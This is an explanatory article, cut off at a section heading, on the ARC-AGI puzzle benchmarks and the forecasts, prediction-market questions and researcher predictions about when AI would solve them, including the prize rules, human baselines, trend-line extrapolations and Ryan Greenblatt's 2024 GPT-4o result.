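# Forecasts, prediction markets and bets on when ARC-AGI would be solved

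## What the ARC-AGI tests ask and what counts as solving them

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, so he wanted a test on which stored knowledge would help very little. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only things people grasp very early in life, such as knowing that objects hold together, counting a few of them, and recognizing symmetry. Most people can solve many of the puzzles without practice, but AI systems did badly at them for five years.

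Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran the first contest on the test in 2020. Interest stayed modest until June 2024, when Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, offering more than $1 million. Researchers had been guessing since 2019 when AI would solve the test. Now the prize's founders, their critics and the users of forecasting sites put dates and odds on it too. Their forecasts did not all refer to the same event. The test has three versions, each with several sets of puzzles, and the sets have different rules about who may enter and how much computing they may use. "Human level" has no fixed value either, since measurements of human performance on the puzzles range from about 60% to 98%.

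### One puzzle, step by step

*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), an early study of people solving these puzzles, used a very simple one to teach volunteers the format. The volunteer sees a few pairs of grids, each with an input and an output. The input contains a piece of red line and a piece of cyan line. In the output, the red line runs all the way across, the cyan line runs all the way down, and the cell where they cross is yellow. The volunteer has to guess this rule from the pairs, check that it reproduces every output shown, and then apply it to a new input grid.

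The solver starts with a blank grid, chooses its height and width, and colours it in, rather than picking from a list of answers. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the rule for the red and cyan lines doesn't help with another puzzle in the same study, where the answer is the most common object in the picture. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per puzzle. ARC Prize now allows two, because a few puzzles can be interpreted in more than one way.

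ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but has puzzles that combine several rules. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the solver must crop the picture to a frame, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into its matching hole.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the paired grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trial and error. The score for each completed level is a human action count divided by the AI's action count, squared, so an AI can finish a level without getting full marks (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI earns 1% for that level.

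### The sets of puzzles and the rules of the prize

A test whose answers are on the internet soon stops testing anything, so each version comes in parts with different degrees of secrecy.

| Set | Who can see it | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | everyone | 400 puzzles | 1,000 puzzles | none |
| Public evaluation | everyone | 400 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 25 games (demonstration only) |
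| Semi-private evaluation | companies whose hosted models take the test | 100 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Private evaluation | no outside party, with rare exceptions for ARC-AGI-3 | 100 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 55 games |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' servers, so testing them means sending the puzzles there. ARC Prize added it to ARC-AGI-1 in mid-2024. Scores on different sets of ARC-AGI-1 are not directly comparable, because the public evaluation puzzles have generally proved easier than the private ones, according to Chollet and colleagues. They also estimate that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles by the end of 2024, and each score gave a little information about the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, they matched the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage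 point between them.

Only entries in the yearly Kaggle contest can win the grand prize, and only their scores on the private set count. ARC Prize's 2025 rules required a score of at least 85% at a cost of roughly $2.50 per puzzle, with no internet access, which rules out models that run only on a company's own servers. Each entry had four mid-range graphics processors and twelve hours for 240 puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) valued that at about $50 per submission, or about 21 cents per puzzle, so the hardware was a much tighter limit than the $2.50. Winners must also publish their code for anyone to use. In 2024 the team with the best score in the contest did not publish its code, so it was ineligible for any prize. If nobody reaches 85% in a given year, the grand prize money rolls over to the next. The grand prize was $500,000 when the 2024 contest opened and $700,000 in 2025.

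The open leaderboard, which ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-Pub in 2024, is a separate ranking whose entries are not eligible for the prize money. It admits commercial models, tests them on the semi-private set, and allows far more computing. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) set the limit at $10,000 a run in *ARC Prize 2024*, compared with about $10 of computing for a contest entry. Since March 2025 the leaderboard has shown cost per puzzle next to the score. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation also tightened the rules. A model on the official ranking gets a short general prompt and no tools from the testers, and nobody may wrap it in software written for the games. People who write such software (a "harness") can post their results on a community leaderboard, which the foundation does not check by default.

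### Where 85% came from, and how well people do

The threshold comes from a study whose participants learned the format on the red and cyan lines. Johnson and colleagues recruited 95 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each of them ten puzzles from a pool of 40, with three attempts at each puzzle. On average, 83.8% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it. But the 40 puzzles came from the training set, the easier of the two published sets, and the team used only puzzles with a single test grid and an answer no larger than 15 by 15 cells.

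In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that she was not sure why the founders had chosen 85%, but she linked it to the 84% from the Mechanical Turk study. The ARC Prize website justified the figure more loosely, as high enough to call the test solved and low enough to allow for flaws in it. Mitchell also suspected that 84% was too high an estimate for the harder evaluation puzzles.

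*H-ARC*, a September 2024 paper by LeGris, Vong and colleagues, reported how 1,729 crowd workers did on all 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. With three attempts, people averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set. With two attempts, the number that AI systems get, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. The public evaluation set is the published set closest to the private puzzles that decide the prize. The average crowd worker with two attempts scored about 25 points below the threshold that was supposed to represent human performance, and the private puzzles are probably harder.

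These averages are uncertain because about a quarter of the people who started on the evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing. Depending on how their missing answers are filled in, the three-attempt average could be anything from 55.9% to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues warn that the figure describes what a paid internet worker will typically do at a given rate of pay. They put more weight on the finding that, for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried it found the answer. Two people who tested the private puzzles for ARC-AGI-1's makers scored 97% and 98%, but this is a small sample, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the private puzzles never had an official human baseline. The 85% threshold therefore lies somewhere between the scores of a crowd worker and a capable, motivated adult. That makes it a reasonable target, but it is not the average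 human score on the private puzzles, which decide the prize.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers ran their own in-person tests with 407 participants, who received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. At the launch, ARC Prize published two human scores, a panel score of 100% and an average of 60%. The panel score means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, not that anyone solved them all. By ARC Prize's count, nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. The organisers removed candidate puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, which all but guaranteed the 100%. The average depends on the method of counting, and the later technical paper reports 66% over all attempts and 75% when each puzzle counts equally. All three averages are below 85%, which remained the prize threshold.

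The launch table also lists an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts. But 64.2% is the H-ARC figure for three attempts, and the figure for two is 60.2%. With that correction, people did about equally well on both versions, at least going by the 60% average for ARC-AGI-2.

The human mark on ARC-AGI-3 is 100%, not 85%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* studied 458 participants and found that at least two people finished each game. The organisers first set the standard by the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median player, so a full score now means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that median player. An average member of the public would still score well under 100%, because the median covers only the people who completed the level, and many did not. All ten players finished one of the public games,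 but only two of 14 finished another.

### Four events under one name

Someone who predicts that AI will "solve ARC-AGI" could therefore mean any of the following:

1. Some AI system scores 85%, whoever owns it and whatever it costs to run.
2. Some AI system scores 85% while staying under a stated cost, such as the open leaderboard's limit in 2024.
3. An open-source entry scores 85% on the private set within the contest's limits, and wins the grand prize.
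4. An AI system does as well as people do, where the answer depends on which people.

Suppose a company's closed model scores 86% on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, at $400 a puzzle. It has passed the 85% mark and far outscored the average crowd worker. But the run cost $40,000, four times the leaderboard's old limit. The model also cannot enter the contest, and its score is 11 points below that of the weaker of the two private testers. A newspaper could report that the test had been solved, and the organisers could truthfully reply that the prize was still available. Something similar happened with OpenAI's o3-preview in December 2024. ARC Prize's web page *ARC-AGI-1* describes the model's result as the first effective solution of the challenge, but the grand prize went unclaimed that year and the next.

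The four events are not independent. An entry that wins the grand prize also shows that some AI system can reach 85%, and can do so cheaply, but a system could reach 85%, even cheaply, without winning the prize. Leaving aside the differences between puzzle sets, a consistent forecaster therefore can't think the grand prize more likely by a given date than a score of 85% by any system at any cost, and may well think it much less likely.

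### How to read the forecasts

Forecasting sites handle this kind of ambiguity with resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance that determine how a question will be settled. Two questions with nearly the same title can have different criteria, and then their forecasts are not comparable. The sites also express probability in different ways.

Metaculus participants stake no money. For a question about a date, each participant spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines their answers into a community prediction with a median and two quartiles. Suppose the question is when a new railway line will open, and the site shows a lower quartile of March 2029, a median of June 2030 and an upper quartile of January 2033. Together, the participants give the line a 25% chance of opening before March 2029, a 50% chance of opening before June 2030, and a 25% chance of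 opening after January 2033 or never. An opening in January 2029 would be a surprise, but not an extreme one, because they gave roughly a 25% chance to an opening that early or earlier. An opening in 2026 would be more surprising, but we can't work out how much more from these three dates alone.

Manifold is a play-money market. Traders use a site currency to buy shares in "yes" or "no", and a "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If "yes" shares in "the line opens by the end of 2029" sell for 0.30, the price implies a chance of about 30%. A trader who believes the true chance is 50% expects to get back 0.50 for every 0.30 spent, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The price in a busy market reflects many such disagreements, but in a quiet market it may reflect one person's trades, so it is worth checking the number of traders before relying on a price.

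Good Judgment Open, another site without stakes, often divides the possible outcomes into ranges and asks for a probability on each. For example, forecasters might give the best score on some test by the end of the year a 20% chance of being below 50, 45% of being from 50 to 70, 25% of being from 70 to 85, and 10% of being 85 or above. Adding the top two ranges gives a 35% chance of at least 70. The median is between 50 and 70, because the cumulative probability passes one half there, and it is about 63 if the 45% is spread evenly across that range. Final scores of 86 and 99 would both fall in the top range, and the forecast doesn't show which of them the forecasters thought more likely.

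## The first predictions, 2019 to 2023

ARC's designer, François Chollet, was the first to predict how AI would do on the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the November 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, he wrote that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique" (Chollet, 2019). He explicitly included deep learning, the field's dominant approach, which trains large neural networks on many examples. These networks do well on situations that resemble their training data, but that is little help when a puzzle uses a new rule and gives only about three worked examples of it.

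This claim was about methods and had no date, so somebody could have invented a suitable method the next year without contradicting it. Chollet also called his claims for the test highly speculative, and he thought a public contest would quickly expose any shortcut for scoring well on the puzzles without general reasoning.

Kaggle opened that contest in February 2020, with $20,000 in prizes and a deadline of 27 May. Chollet posted two forecasts on Twitter as it began, and the technology site TechTalks (2020) reproduced both. On 13 February he wrote that "someone smart & motivated" could, in a few weeks, develop an approach that solved about 5 to 10% of the hidden puzzles, and said he had some evidence for this. The next day he wrote that he had designed the test to be difficult and did not expect it to be "fully solved in 10 years". But he knew that program synthesis, in which a computer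 searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output, could already solve part of it.

The two posts are consistent if the puzzles vary widely in difficulty. A known technique would solve a few almost at once, and the rest would remain unsolved until someone found a better one.

### The contests of 2020, 2022 and 2023

The 2020 contest supported his advice about program synthesis. Contestants wrote libraries of small operations by hand, and a computer tried them in different combinations, keeping any combination that reproduced all the example outputs. One contestant later described a puzzle that could be solved in two steps, by cutting out the object and then repeating it once to the side. The same contestant said in Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* that almost everyone ended up with similar operations, such as cutting out parts by colour or shape,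 recolouring them, checking for symmetry, and moving or copying objects.

The winner, who competed as "icecuber", used only this kind of brute-force search and solved about 21 of the 100 private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues later reported that no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, released the same year, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when testers asked it directly for the answers.

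Brute-force search gets much harder as programs get longer. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs, a million three-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs. Each extra step multiplies the work by 100, so a computer ten times faster can't search even one step further. Until 2023, most of the improvement came from people writing better libraries.

Chollet and Lab42, a Swiss non-profit AI laboratory, held the next two contests under the name ARCathon, each with $100,000 in prizes. The 2022 contest drew 118 teams. Michael Hodel won it and later wrote one of the strongest libraries of operations for the test. More than 265 teams entered in 2023. Two of them, Team SM and MindsAI, tied for first place with 30%, according to the history published by ARC Prize.

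The record is slightly higher in other accounts. Chollet and colleagues credit MindsAI with 33% at the end of the 2023 competition, and their chart of record scores rises from 20.6% in 2020 to 28.5%, 31.4% and then 34.3% before the 2024 contest. By any of these figures, the best score had risen by only 10 to 14 points in nearly four years.

Much of that gain was possible from the start. A combination of the top two methods from 2020 scored 31%, as Mitchell noted in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the private puzzles using various kinds of brute-force search, though no single program could solve that many at the time.

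### How Chollet's forecasts turned out

Chollet's short-range forecast was too low as a guide to the contest. His upper figure was 10% of the puzzles, and the winner solved at least 20%. But he was describing what one capable person could do in a few weeks, and the winner had about fifteen weeks. The forecast was sound as a minimum, and program synthesis had partial success in the contest's first three months, as he had expected.

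His claim about machine learning also held up in 2020. The only approach that worked was a search through hand-written operations, with no learning involved. His claim about shortcuts held up less well. After the contest, Chollet took the low winning score as a sign that no obvious shortcut existed. But by the end of 2024 he and his colleagues had concluded from the 49% figure that a large part of the test was too vulnerable to brute force to provide useful information about general intelligence. The contest had exposed a partial shortcut, which was hard to see in the winning score because different programs had solved different puzzles.

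The ten-year forecast, which runs until February 2030, is harder to score because Chollet did not define "fully". If "fully solved" means that an AI system scores 85%, the forecast failed in less than half that time, since OpenAI's o3-preview passed that mark in December 2024. If it means meeting the grand prize's conditions, with an open entry that scores 85% within the contest's computing limits, nobody did so on the 2020 private puzzles before the competition moved on to ARC-AGI-2. But Chollet can't have meant this, because the grand prize did not exist in 2020. The most literal meaning is that a system solves every puzzle, and o3-preview's score of about 87% fell short of that.

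Chollet's wording is defensible if read literally, but most of the forecast is not. A reader in 2020 would have taken the post to mean that the test would remain a serious obstacle for about a decade, and ARC Prize itself dates the first effective solution to 2024. By that reading, Chollet was wrong by at least five years. How badly this reflects on his judgment depends on how confident he was, and he gave no probability. "I don't expect" could mean a 40% chance of a solution within ten years, which would make the miss unremarkable, or a 2% chance, which would make it a serious error.

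### Other forecasts from the period

Few other dated predictions from these years are on record. The journalist at TechTalks correctly doubted that anyone would solve the challenge by the end of May 2020, though this was easy to predict. The contestant who wrote for Weights & Biases recalled that the organisers had been confident nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 puzzles. If so, they were wrong by a single puzzle. But this is one person's memory from about two years later, and it may be unreliable, because the same account says the test had 300 puzzles in total, while the public ones alone number 800.

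Metaculus had one early question that seems to concern the contest. On 6 March 2020, about three weeks after the contest began, the user isinlor (2020) asked whether an AI system would soon solve at least a fifth of a set of new puzzles resembling those in IQ tests. The question's title does not mention ARC, but its dates and threshold fit the contest. It had 92 forecasters, ended with a community prediction of 99%, and resolved as "yes" on 11 May, sixteen days before the contest deadline.

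The closing figure of 99% is very weak evidence of foresight, because Kaggle showed the contestants' scores on a public leaderboard during the contest, and anyone forecasting near the end could look up the best score. A forecast from the first few days would be far more informative, because 20% was then twice the upper end of Chollet's range. The closing figure doesn't show whether the forecasters already disagreed with him in March or only followed the leaderboard in May.

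Researchers who wrote about the test mostly did not commit to dates. Mitchell's survey *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents ARC as a promising new way to compare machines with people, which is a judgment about the test, not a forecast. After the 2020 contest, Chollet said that human parity would take a while, without saying how long. In January 2024, the blog post *The IQ Test That AI Can’t Pass* described the 30% score from the latest ARCathon as excellent progress on a very hard problem, though nowhere near a pass. The post cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's warning not to bet against deep learning, and allowed that a future language model might do much better. It said others thought the test needed a new approach, perhaps one that combined neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. These were the two main camps, but neither view came with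 a deadline, so neither can be scored as a forecast.

Forecasts from this period may be scarce partly because there was no agreed event to predict. The grand prize and its 85% threshold came only in 2024. Before then, anyone predicting a date first had to decide what would count as solving the test.

### A straight line from the contest scores

A forecaster in early 2024 could have projected a date from the contest scores alone. The record rose from 20.6% in late May 2020 to 34.3% in early 2024, a gain of 13.7 points in about 3.7 years, or 3.7 points a year. At that pace, gaining the remaining 50.7 points needed to reach 85% would take another 13.7 years, until late 2037.

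The date this calculation gives depends heavily on which two points the line goes through, though its simplicity and use of real results may make it look more objective than Chollet's hunch. The language-model row in the table below uses figures from Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted: 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, in 2024.

| Line drawn through | Points gained per year | Reaches 85% in |
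|---|---|---|
| Best entry in 2020 (20.6%) and record in early 2024 (34.3%) | 3.7 | late 2037 |
| Best entry in 2020 (20.6%) and ARCathon winners in December 2023 (30%) | 2.7 | about 2044 |
| Top two 2020 methods combined (31%) and record in early 2024 (34.3%) | 0.9 | about 2081 |
| Language models without special methods, 2020 (0%) and 2024 (5%) | 1.25 | about 2088 |
| Best entry in 2020 (20.6%) and best entry in November 2024 (55.5%) | 7.8 | 2028 |

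All but the last of these lines were available by mid-2024, and their predicted dates differ by half a century. The last line adds only one score, the result of the 2024 contest, which makes the predicted date nine years earlier.

The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. In 2024, ARC Prize tested icecuber's old program on other sets of puzzles. The program scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. That 22-point gap, for one unchanged program, is larger than the whole gain in the record between 2020 and early 2024. The contests at least used the same 100 private puzzles each time, but this let contestants tune their programs to the scores. Contestants would probably remove new code that didn't change their score, and some of the slow rise may reflect that.

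The rules also changed. According to ARC Prize, the contest before the 2024 ARC Prize gave each entry a weaker graphics processor and five hours, compared with twelve hours in 2024. More importantly, effort varied from year to year, while drawing a trend line over time means assuming that it stayed about the same. There was no contest in 2021, and the three contests up to 2023 offered a total of $220,000. The 2024 contest offered a far larger prize and drew 1,430 teams.

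The line could also have been too optimistic. Easy puzzles are usually solved first, and there was good reason to expect brute-force search to stall on the rest, since longer programs take much more computation to find. A forecaster who understood that might have picked a date well after 2037.

The line could not show a change of method, and one was already under way. In 2023, MindsAI began training a neural network further on each new puzzle during the test. The network first trains on a large stock of similar puzzles. For each new puzzle, the program then makes extra practice material from the few worked examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, and adjusts the network before it produces an answer. This addresses the weakness Chollet had pointed out in 2019, because the network no longer relies only on earlier training when a puzzle uses an unfamiliar rule.

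*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes the method behind MindsAI's results and measures how much each part helped. In one part, the network answers several altered versions of the same puzzle, the alterations are reversed, and the final answer is chosen by vote. This made accuracy on the private puzzles 2.6 times as high, and training on each puzzle during the test roughly tripled it again. According to Chollet and colleagues, no network that answered directly without such training had scored above 11% by the end of 2024. A trend line through the 2020 to 2023 records mostly reflects improvements in hand-written search, but by the end of that period one of the two joint leaders had reached its score largely by using a neural network.

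## What the prize's founders and their critics predicted in June 2024

On 11 June 2024, the day the ARC Prize opened, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the largest language model of the following year wouldn't master the test (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Patel suggested 80% as the mark. Chollet replied that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach it within a year. Unlike his ten-year forecast of 2020, this one had a specific score and a deadline, June 2025, but he still gave no probability.

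He also said that it could happen, and that if it did, he would want to know how. A company might generate millions of puzzles like the published ones, train a model on them, and count on some overlap with the hidden ones. He would regard that as memorization, so a score of 80% would have proved his forecast wrong without necessarily changing his mind about language models. Later in the interview he conceded that such a score would "quite possibly" mean that AI was on track for general intelligence, provided nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test.

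Knoop, his co-founder, was instead forecasting the outcome of the $500,000 grand prize. He did not expect anyone to win it in 2024 and thought the test would take years to solve. Patel recognized that these were separate predictions. Near the end of the conversation, he said he wanted to find out both whether an open entry could solve the test and whether scale alone could.

### Why the founders expected a long wait

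Chollet's scepticism rested on his view of a language model as a huge store of small programs learned from text, which answers a question by retrieving a program that fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at a shift of nine. A model that had learned the general method would handle any shift equally well. On this view, a model should have no stored program to retrieve for an ARC puzzle, because every puzzle has its own rule.

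Chollet acknowledged that Jack Cole, who led the MindsAI team, was getting good results with a language model. But Cole's program kept training the model on each new puzzle during the test, and Chollet said the score would fall to 1 or 2% without this step. He expected the eventual solution to search for new programs step by step, with a neural network suggesting where to look. He considered that search the hard part of intelligence and said nobody had built it yet.

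Knoop relied more on the track record. He applied to ARC what a statistician at his company, Zapier, had once told him: "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". Four weeks into the contest, he said on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, that he had been drawn to ARC because progress on it had slowed since 2019, while AI systems were reaching human level on other benchmarks faster and faster.

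If we know only that a problem has survived for *T* years, and not whether we are seeing it early or late in its life, the statistician's rule gives it a *T* / (*T* + *t*) chance of surviving at least *t* more years. ARC was about 4.6 years old in June 2024, so the formula gives an 11% chance of a solution by the end of that year, 18% within a year and about 40% within three years. The chance reaches 50% in early 2029. Knoop's own estimate was fairly close to this. He told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that he had started the year expecting it to take at least three or four years for anyone to win the grand prize.

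The rule treats all years alike, even those when little effort went into solving ARC, as does a trend line through the contest scores. According to Knoop, only one or two in ten of the researchers he asked had heard of ARC before the prize, and the whole purpose of the prize was to increase the effort.

Knoop seems to have understood this, because he also promised a larger prize if the test went unsolved for another three months. The promise makes sense, even though he expected the test to last for years, if he thought there were two possibilities. The test might have an easy weakness that had gone unnoticed because so few people had looked, in which case someone would quickly find it for a million dollars, or it might have none and take years to solve. Three months without a winner would make the second possibility more likely. By late October the awards for the best papers had gone up from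 $50,000 to $75,000.

### Patel's case for a sudden rise

Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, so his argument shouldn't be scored as a forecast, but it was the best case anyone made to the founders for a quick solution. He pointed to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Their creators, students at the time, had meant them to be tests of general intelligence, and within a few years AI systems had achieved near-perfect scores on both. Scores on such tests tend to rise slowly at first and then quickly, and Patel asked why ARC would be different.

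He attributed the pattern to reliability. A model may have the right idea about a problem long before it can apply that idea without a mistake. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve the puzzle less than 1% of the time. At 80% per step it solves about 11%, at 95% about 60%, and at 98% about 82%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore barely changes the score at first, then raises it quickly. Cole had reached about 35% with a model of 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and Patel noted that the leading models were about a thousand times larger.

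Chollet called this an empirical question and said that Cole's method was different in kind because it let the model learn during the test. Patel reported that even his most optimistic friends in the field thought scale alone was insufficient. They expected researchers to add deliberate reasoning by rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, and thought this would be fairly straightforward and happen within a couple of years. Chollet and these friends agreed that something was missing but disagreed about how hard it would be to add. What AI companies did next was much closer to what the friends described.

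Patel also thought that models trained on images from the start might do much better at visual puzzles. Chollet answered that reading the grids was not the problem, because they were small and easy to write out as text, and models fine-tuned on some of the puzzles could solve slight variations of them.

### Greenblatt's 50%

Before the interview, Patel had described the test to two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, was sure that language models could beat the existing record, and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt set out to show it. On 17 June, six days after the prize opened, Greenblatt (2024) reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that he had scored 50% on a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model scored 9% on the public evaluation puzzles when ARC Prize asked it directly for the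 answers.

Greenblatt's method had GPT-4o write programs instead of answers. For each puzzle, he gave the model the grids as images and in several text formats, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and asked it to work out the rule and write a short Python program that applies it. Most of these programs were wrong, so he asked for about 5,000 per puzzle and ran each one on the puzzle's example grids, where the right output is known. He picked the 12 most promising failures and showed the model each one's output next to the correct output. The model then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. Greenblatt chose the answer to the test grid by a vote among the programs that reproduced every example.

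Without the corrections, the method solved 37% of the puzzles. With them, it also solved about a fifth of the remaining puzzles, which brought the total to 50%. With 100 puzzles the standard error is about 5 points, so the true figure for the full set could easily have been 45% or 55%.

Greenblatt also measured how the score depended on the number of programs. Before the correction step, each doubling added about 3 percentage points, from which he estimated that a final score of 70% would take about 2 million programs per puzzle. By the same reasoning, the prize threshold of 85% would take about 150 million. The correction step solves a fifth of the puzzles that the first stage misses, so the first stage must solve 62.5% for a final score of 70% and 81.25% for a final score of 85%. Gaining those 18.75 points takes 6.25 more doublings, which multiplies the number of programs by about 76.

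Knoop said that generating the 8,000 programs per puzzle cost about $10,000. If that covered 100 puzzles, each program cost 1.25 cents, and the total cost grows as follows.

| Final score | Programs per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Cost for 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 70% | 2 million | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| 85% | 150 million | $1.9 million | $190 million |

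The last row is very rough, because it lies about 15 doublings beyond what Greenblatt ran, and he expected the straight line to fail within ten. But it shows that nobody was going to reach 85% by running this program for longer, since the grand prize would have covered the cost of about a quarter of one puzzle.

The table is a misleading guide to dates, though, because it holds the method and the model fixed. Greenblatt calculated that with his first, plainest prompt and no corrections, he would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%. Six days of work on the prompts and the correction step cut the number of programs needed to 8,000, a reduction of nearly 200 times. Others continued to find improvements of this kind. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists a verified score of 53.6% by Jeremy Berman at the end of the 2024 contest, on a leaderboard whose spending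 limit Greenblatt had already reached in June.

Some of GPT-4o's failures also had little to do with reasoning. Greenblatt found that it often misread the pictures and could not extract the colours from grids larger than 12 by 12. That supports Patel's point about vision more than Chollet's. However, the model also had text versions of the grids and still made many mistakes.

### What the result proved

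Greenblatt had compared his 50% on the public puzzles with the previous record of 34%, but that record was for the harder private puzzles. Mitchell explained in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had confused the two sets. A commenter on Greenblatt's post put the MindsAI program at 52% on the public puzzles, slightly above his own score. Greenblatt replied that he would not have claimed a record if he had known. GPT-4o might also have been trained on the public puzzles, since they are on the internet. But a version of the method with fewer programs scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on ARC Prize's new semi-private set, so memorized answers can't explain much of the result.

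What it said about language models was harder to agree on. Greenblatt argued that one of three claims had to be false:

- A score of 50% requires at least a little learning during the test.
- Picking the best of some 6,000 programs does not itself count as learning.
- Language models never learn anything while answering.

He rejected the third, arguing that picking the best of 6,000 random programs would not work, so GPT-4o must have been learning something about each puzzle from its examples. But writing many programs, running them and keeping the ones that work is also a form of program synthesis, which Chollet had been recommending. Chollet had already said in the interview that adding a code interpreter would be legitimate. Mitchell objected for a different reason, that so much searching defeats the purpose of the test. A good chess player examines few moves because she understands the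 position, and Mitchell doubted that a program that tries thousands of rules has that kind of understanding.

Greenblatt's argument seems right, since it requires only that a little learning took place. It doesn't show that the learning was close to human level, and he didn't claim it was. The dispute makes Chollet's forecast harder to score, because he had said that "an LLM" would probably not reach 80%, and nobody had agreed on whether a language model combined with a search program was still an LLM.

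### Five conditional forecasts

Greenblatt also put probabilities on five predictions in his post, which made him far more explicit than either founder. Most are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one thing if another happens. For example, a forecast of a 60% chance that organisers will cancel a match if it rains doesn't give the chance of rain, and a dry day can't show whether the forecast was right or wrong. To get the overall chance of cancellation, we would also need the chance of rain and the chance of cancellation on a dry day.

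| Probability | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Three top machine-learning engineers get a year, $10 million of computing and permission to fine-tune GPT-4o | They could beat a typical crowd worker on the evaluation puzzles for under $100 a puzzle |
| 35% | The same | They could reach 85% |
| 60% | A next-generation model such as GPT-5 is much better at basic vision, for example above 85% on the hard part of the image test Vibe-Eval | Greenblatt's own method, with minor changes, beats a typical crowd worker when run on that model |
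| 30% | The same | It reaches 85% |
| 80% | None, beyond the arrival of such models | Next-generation models substantially advance performance on ARC-AGI |

In both pairs the second probability is half the first, so Greenblatt apparently thought that a system that could beat a typical crowd worker would have a 50% chance of also reaching 85%. He guessed that the typical worker would score around 70% on these puzzles. The H-ARC averages published that September were lower, so the lower threshold was easier to reach than he had assumed.

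Only the last forecast has a clear answer today. It came true by December 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview scored more than 85%, up from 5% for plain GPT-4o. "Substantially" is vague, but that increase satisfies any reading of it. One correct forecast at 80% probability is little evidence of how good a forecaster he is, since an overconfident person and a timid one would both have put the chance above one half.

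The first two will probably never be tested directly, because they are about what a hypothetical team could do with one model that is now long out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives indirect evidence. It reports that the cheaper of two o3-preview runs scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, well above a typical crowd worker, at about $27 a puzzle, well under $100. Greenblatt took this as support for his 70%, and thought in hindsight that his 35% had probably been too low, even though o3-preview needed far more than $100 a puzzle to pass 85%. His forecasts look reasonable but remain unconfirmed, because o3-preview was not the fine-tuned GPT-4o he had specified.

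The middle pair is still open in principle. Greenblatt published his code, so anyone could run it on a newer model that passes the vision test and see what it scores. A high score that a newer model gets with its own built-in reasoning doesn't count, because the forecast was about his method. The forecast had no deadline, so the lack of such a run doesn't count against him.

None of the five gives a date for an AI system reaching 85%. Greenblatt did expect scale to solve the test eventually, with the leading closed models ahead. When a reader suggested that such models might get a high score a year or more before anything eligible for the contest, he agreed that this seemed likely. This was one of the best forecasts of the summer, since the grand prize was still unclaimed a year after o3-preview passed 85%. After o3, he admitted that he hadn't expected such a high score so soon and had lost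 some play money on Manifold as a result.

### From July to November

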